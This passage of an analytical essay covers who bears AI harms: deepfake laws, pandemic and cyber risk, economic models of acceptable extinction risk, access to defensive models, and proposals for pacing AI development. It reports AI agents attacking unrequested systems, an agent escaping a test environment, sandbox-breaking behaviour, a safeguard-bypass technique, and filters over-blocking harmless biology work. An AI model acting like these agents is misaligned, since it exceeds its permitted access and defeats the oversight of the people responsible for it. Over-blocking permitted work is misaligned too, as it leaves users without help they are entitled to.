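Four cases are too few to show which feature matters. If the speed of the response had nothing to do with the victims' wealth, the harm with the poorest victims would still have a one in four chance of being addressed last. The scores are also correlated, since the harm whose victims have the least influence is also the one that others fear least. A fifth case might separate these features, but people tend to remember harms that caused a scandal, so any such list leaves out harms that few people have noticed.

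The ranking of the cases also depends on how we measure time. If we count until the Take It Down Act instead of Virginia's law, the response to deepfakes took 89 months and ranks last. If we start from the school cases of autumn 2023, when cheap nudifiers had brought the harm to ordinary teenagers, the Act took 19 months. For data centres, Virginia residents had complained about noise for years before the PJM auction, and Ohio's order did nothing for them. The ranking is therefore less reliable than the comparison within EU law or the one between Boxtown and the homeowners of Prince William County.

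Some deepfake laws may have passed easily as much because their opponents were weak as because the victims were influential. In Wilson's terms, a harm should be harder to regulate when its victims face an organised industry. Nudifier companies are often anonymous and based abroad, and politicians don't want to defend them. Companies with more to lose do resist, as when xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's broad ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026), a critic of both nudifiers and Musk, thinks the law is so badly drafted that it is probably unconstitutional.

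Many of these laws also cost companies little to obey. Meta, Google and Snap supported the Take It Down Act, and large platforms already had systems for removing copyrighted material on request. In an earlier experiment described by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported intimate images on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them in three weeks. It quickly removed images reported for copyright infringement. This suggests that platforms were able to remove non-consensual images but lacked a reason to do so.

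California provides a clearer test of whether cost to companies affects which measures pass. On the same day in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one chatbot bill, SB 243, which requires reminders and crisis referrals, and vetoed a stricter one, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. The victims, their parents and the publicity were the same for both bills. Technology companies had lobbied hard against AB 1064, though Newsom's stated reason for the veto was that the bill might keep minors from using such tools at all. Victims with influential allies may therefore win only the measures that cost companies least.

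Finally, passing a law does not necessarily reduce the harm. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) studied three websites after the House passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025 and MrDeepFakes, a leading site for deepfake pornography, closed a few days later. They compared activity in the three sites' deepfake sections with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, based on the same sites' sections for other pornography. Sharing of deepfakes and requests for new ones rose. The study can't separate the effects of two events so close together, and users who moved from the closed site probably explain some of the increase. The platforms' duty to remove images had not yet begun, so the results are evidence only about the Act's early effect on users.

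The ten nudifier sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz checked received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026, five months after platforms had to start removing images. A year before, ten leading sites had received just over 10 million (Indicator, *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, 2025). The two lists may not cover the same sites, so the real increase could be smaller, but a large fall seems unlikely. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 nudifier apps (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026). In November, three senators were still asking technology companies why their app stores and advertisements carried such apps (U.S. Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps*, 2026).

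Banning nudifier apps also leaves the models that power them available. The research group AI Forensics examined programs that users had put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and only 3 percent of the programs checked their output, according to The Next Web. Anyone can use such a program without visiting a nudifier site, so even a successful ban might move the abuse somewhere harder to count. Repeating UNICEF's survey in the same 11 countries would avoid this problem, because it asks children whether someone has made such an image of them with any tool.

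## Catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI

Sexual deepfakes have already harmed more than a million children, but the worst harms that people fear from AI have not happened yet. Catastrophic misuse could include using AI to create a dangerous pathogen or to attack power grids and hospitals. People could also lose control of AI systems whose aims conflict with their own. Scientists and executives often describe these as risks to everyone. This is only partly true, and not everyone shares in the profits from building the systems that create the risk.

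### Who would lose most

In the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, death rates were more than 30 times as high in some places as in others. Murray and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2006 that the pandemic killed about 0.2 percent of people in Denmark and 4.4 percent in part of central India, and that income explained much of the variation. They calculated that if a similar virus had struck in 2004, 96 percent of the deaths would have been in developing countries. People who live near good hospitals and vaccine factories can also expect to suffer less from an engineered pathogen, as they did from Covid-19.

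Nobody can predict which age group a pathogen that does not yet exist would kill. Covid-19 mostly killed older people, while the 1918 virus killed unusually many young adults. Voters' reasons to prevent such a pathogen are therefore similar across age groups within a country but differ between countries.

Losses from attacks on infrastructure depend mostly on how well the victims defend themselves. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and Britain's National Audit Office found that every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple steps. But attacks elsewhere can still harm countries with good defences. A month after WannaCry, an attack aimed at Ukraine shut down computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk, which put its losses at up to $300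 million.

A loss of control that killed everyone would come closest to a uniform risk, because nobody could buy their way out of it. A less extreme loss of control would hurt some people much more than others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, though nobody was hurt. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he also reports similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such damage would fall hardest on people who depend on online services and on organisations without good backups.

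### When one person gets most of the gain

The ten people in the earlier example only had to decide how much to spend on reducing a harm. With AI, the activity that creates the danger also makes money. Suppose one of the ten can build a powerful AI system that has probability p of causing a disaster in which everyone loses 100. Before anybody learns whether it is safe, the system earns 20, of which the developer gets 11 and the other nine get 1 each.

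Suppose building an AI system would bring its developer a gain of 11 and nine other people a gain of 1 each, with some risk of a catastrophe in which all ten lose 100. Everyone is equally exposed, but they disagree about whether to build it. The developer comes out ahead on average if the risk is below 11 percent, and the others only if it is below 1 percent. The group's total gain is 20 and its expected loss is 1,000 times the risk, so the system is worth building only if the risk is below 2 percent. At 5 percent, the developer is 6 better off on average, each of the others is 4 worse off, and the group is 30 worse off.

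More generally, suppose n people would each lose L, and the developer gets b out of a total gain of B. The developer wants to build if

pL < b,

but building is good for the group only if

pnL < B.

The developer will accept too much risk whenever their share of the gain, b/B, is larger than an equal share, 1/n. Here the developer gets 55 percent of the gain, 5.5 times an equal share, and so accepts 5.5 times as much risk as is best for the group.

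A majority vote would allow a risk of only 1 percent, which is slightly too strict because the nine people other than the developer ignore the developer's profit. If all ten shared the gain equally, each would get 2 and they would all agree on 2 percent. Taxing AI profits and spreading the money widely could therefore reduce both inequality and disagreement about safety. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would also help with smaller disasters, but a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

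Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will build an equally dangerous system and take the profit if the developer holds back. Holding back then removes only half of the risk, so the developer will accept a risk of up to 22 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the developer will build the system no matter how dangerous it is.

A binding agreement between the developer and the rival would bring the figure back down to 11 percent. That large improvement explains why a company might sincerely ask for limits on the whole industry while refusing to stop alone. But 11 percent is still much more than the 2 percent that is best for the group. If only developers negotiate the limits, they will probably agree on ones that suit people who have more to gain than everyone else.

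### How much risk is growth worth?

The example puts death and money in the same units, which avoids the question of how much extra income would justify a chance of extinction. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, answers it with a simple rule. Suppose that using advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. Using it is worthwhile as long as

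δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times consumption per person, so v is about 6. If AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year, it would be worth accepting a risk of extinction of up to about 1.7 percent a year.

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and need extra money less. How quickly it rises depends on a parameter, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich they already are. If γ is 2 or more, welfare approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

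The result depends heavily on γ. If the yearly risk is 1 percent and γ is 1, Jones finds that society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption would be 55 times as high and the total risk of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, society should never start, because 2 percent times 6 is more than 10 percent.

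A more detailed version of the model treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if consumption would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10 percent | AI makes consumption infinite at once | AI raises growth to 10 percent and halves death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
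| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it a great deal. A lower chance of dying from cancer offsets a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe without any need to put a monetary value on life.

The model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the technology is less dangerous. In Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, corrected calculations show that a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, and adopting their view would lower all the figures in the table.

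Jones also assumes that growth benefits everyone equally. If γ is 2 and most people's consumption would grow by only 3 percent a year because the owners of AI companies take most of the gain, the largest extinction risk acceptable for most people falls from 4.9 to 1.5 percent by Jones's formula. The acceptable risk also depends on health. If AI would halve death rates, a person with a 10 percent chance of dying each year, as people in their late eighties have, should accept a risk of up to 49 percent, compared with 29 percent for the average person in the model. People's interests therefore differ even over the risk of extinction, because some would gain more than others by taking it.

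Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. If γ is 2, the rule allows a yearly risk of 4 percent for someone with half the average American's consumption, but only 0.8 percent for someone with twice the average. Opinion surveys loosely fit this pattern. In an Ipsos survey published in 2024, about 80 percent of people in China and Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40 percent in the United States and Canada. But the survey question was about everyday products, and people in rich countries may have other reasons to be wary of them.

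### Are rich developers more careful?

The same reasoning complicates the argument about developers, because a founder who already has a fortune gains little welfare from a larger one. The next table applies Jones's assumptions to a one-time gamble that permanently raises a person's consumption, with the average American's consumption set to 1.

| Person | Consumption before and after | Largest acceptable risk if γ is 1 | Largest acceptable risk if γ is 2 |
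|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizen | 1 to 1.1 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Employee with shares in an AI company | 1 to 10 | 28% | 13% |
| Founder who is already rich | 100 to 1,000 | 18% | 0.13% |

An employee who might become rich should accept far more risk than the public, whether γ is 1 or 2. The founder should accept more risk than the public if γ is 1 but much less if γ is 2. Most economists think γ is above 1, so if rich founders take too much risk, money is probably not the main reason. They may want power or a place in history, or hope to cure diseases. They may also believe somebody else would build the same system less carefully.

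*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a version of this last reason. It argues that developers can change the odds of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. On this view, a careful company can reduce the total risk by staying in the market and showing others what is possible. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and says that rivals take more interest in a safety practice when they lose job candidates over it. This may well happen, but the evidence is one company's account of its own influence. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

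### What countries can do

Spending heavily on preventing extinction can be in a country's own interest. Jones puts the value of a 40-year-old American's life at about $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If every American's life had that value, reducing the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion to the country, about a tenth of its annual GDP. In Olson's terms, the United States would be a privileged group by itself, since it would gain from paying for such a reduction even if no other country helped.

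Extinction differs from climate change, where each country gets only a small part of the benefit of its own emissions cuts. If a large, rich country does little about loss of control, its leaders must doubt that the risk is real, doubt that they can reduce it, or fear that a rival will overtake them. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may well provide some AI safety out of self-interest, but warn that acting separately could also encourage them to race.

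How much a country can do alone depends on the type of safety work. Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's distinctions between total, weakest and best efforts:

| What counts | Example in AI safety | Consequence for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Shared standards for testing AI systems | Many countries must take part, or developers may move to places with looser rules |
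| The weakest effort | Basic safeguards and monitoring wherever people build or use AI | Helping the least prepared countries protects everyone |
| The best effort | A method for proving that a system will behave as intended | Concentrate money on the strongest research teams and share the result |

Protection against misuse depends heavily on the model or supplier with the fewest checks, because people who want to cause harm can seek it out. Protection against loss of control depends on the least careful of the few developers with the most capable systems. A breakthrough in safety research could help all of these developers, but only if they adopt it.

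Safety research is difficult to share because it can also make AI more capable. For example, a technique for understanding how a model works may help engineers improve the model, so a government may not want to give the technique to a rival. Blomquist and colleagues think that monitoring tools, testing procedures, plans for responding to accidents and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from advances in capability. Countries could share these even while they compete.

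Most countries have no company that builds the most capable AI models, so they have no direct control over the main source of the risk. They can still improve their own defences against cyberattacks and disease. They can also make access to their markets conditional on safety, as the European Union does for general-purpose models sold there, although a small country acting alone has little bargaining power. Blomquist and colleagues suggest starting with national and regional rules, since international standards for nuclear safety and aviation grew out of domestic ones. They also suggest that countries with advanced AI but no major rivalry could take the lead on safety, though the countries with the most advanced AI are now competing with one another.

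Poorer countries may worry that safety rules will keep useful technology from them. Climate negotiators dealt with a similar objection by agreeing that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all should act but some should do more. An AI agreement could ask more of countries that host frontier developers. It would also have to give the others something, such as access to defensive tools, because a promise of future abundance does little for a country that expects to fall behind before the abundance arrives.

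### Defensive models for approved organisations

Companies already decide who can use the strongest defensive tools. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

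Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable blocks tasks such as testing a network by trying to break into it, as well as most biology research, and passes these requests to an older model. In a test on 1,829 publicly known software flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent and Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, a difference of about 150 flaws. The gap between approved organisations and ordinary users is probably wider, because ordinary users can't switch the safeguards off.

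The case for restricting access is that finding and fixing a flaw takes the same skill as exploiting it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's widely available models block most cybersecurity work, while vetted professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. Giving defenders a head start lets them fix flaws before attackers find them. Some of the resulting protection is a public good. Mozilla has used successive versions of Claude to find flaws in its Firefox browser, which benefits every Firefox user, including those without approved access.

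When a bank uses the same model to test its own network, however, the protection is mostly private. Attackers who find the bank too difficult may turn to a rural hospital or a water company in a poor country, which may not have the staff to apply for the programme or use the model. Anthropic's first partners included Apple and NVIDIA (Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*), two of the richest companies in the world. If the most influential organisations are also the best protected, they may have less reason to support stronger public rules. Covid vaccines were scarce partly because factories could make only so many doses, but Anthropic restricts access to Mythos by choice and could let many more organisations use it.

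The restrictions did not last, which weakens this objection. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version of a Mythos-level model less than three months after sharing one with only a handful of organisations. In August, it cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent because the safeguards were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests than the previous version. Large companies that buy Anthropic's enterprise service can also scan their code with Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme.

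Each of these steps gives more defenders access to the tools, but also gives attackers more chances to bypass the safeguards. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the US government imposed export controls because of a technique for bypassing its safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models returned with a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Attackers can keep trying, though, and may find another technique. Export controls could also cut off defenders in other countries through a decision by a government they did not elect.

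Restricted access seems reasonable as a temporary measure, particularly for organisations that maintain widely used software. It would be fairer if Anthropic or governments also paid people to help hospitals and utilities that can't apply for themselves. Comparing successful attacks on approved organisations with attacks on similar ones outside the programme would show whether the programme reduces harm or mostly shifts it to organisations without access.

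### Proposals for shared limits

In late 2026, leaders of the two companies proposed ways to slow down together. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, appeared on 30 November. It proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

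OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's own figures a few days earlier. He acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures mattered more (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

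Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan called perplexity an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it has drawbacks that any complete system for pacing AI would have to address. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage, when it learns to solve problems by trial and error. Limiting perplexity would therefore encourage companies to do more of the later stage.

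Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capabilities still improved about 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of downloadable models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into other kinds of training.

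Halving the speed would still be valuable. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The companies are at about the same stage as the players in Reindl's experiment who had announced how much they would pay, except that a company can't easily see whether its rivals are keeping their word.

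Amodei's September plan is meant to solve this by placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has begun working with such evaluators. The next step, common limits among companies in democratic countries, needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, whose compliance would be hardest to check. The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, a much smaller commitment than limiting development.

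### Waiting for somebody else

Amodei's November essay goes further and asks for a law that would require developers to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself without human control, and slow the most advanced development more generally. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). One reason may be that critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that suit itself.

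Existing laws require less. A California law signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A year before signing it, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. As with chatbots for minors, the bill that cost companies less became law. Since August 2025, the EU has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

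Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a statement in May 2023 calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. The EU's rules took effect 26 months later, and Newsom signed California's law after 28 months. By the measure used for harms to particular groups, this response was slower than the response to deepfakes or chatbots and faster than the one to wrongful benefit decisions. The comparison is limited, however, because extinction has no victims who can testify to a legislature.

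Polls show wide agreement that AI is risky but little urgency about it. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans that year for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 80 percent wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed AI development. These polls predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. They also don't measure what people would give up for slower progress, or whether the issue would change their vote.

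Politicians therefore face little pressure from voters, and Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that most politicians judged AI by what it could do at the time, when it looked like an ordinary consumer technology. They may also have been waiting for better information, which is sensible if a mistaken rule would be hard to undo. Companies wait for their rivals to act and governments wait for other governments, so very little can happen even if all of them care about preventing extinction.

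A warning can break this pattern for a while. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Nuclear safety in the United States also improved after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the lessons later contributed to international standards. Attacks on infrastructure and small failures of control are likely to give similar warnings. If companies have to report them, governments and rivals can respond to incidents elsewhere, so California's reporting rule is more useful than one might expect from its fines. Reporting can't help with a system that gives no sign of trouble until people can no longer stop it.
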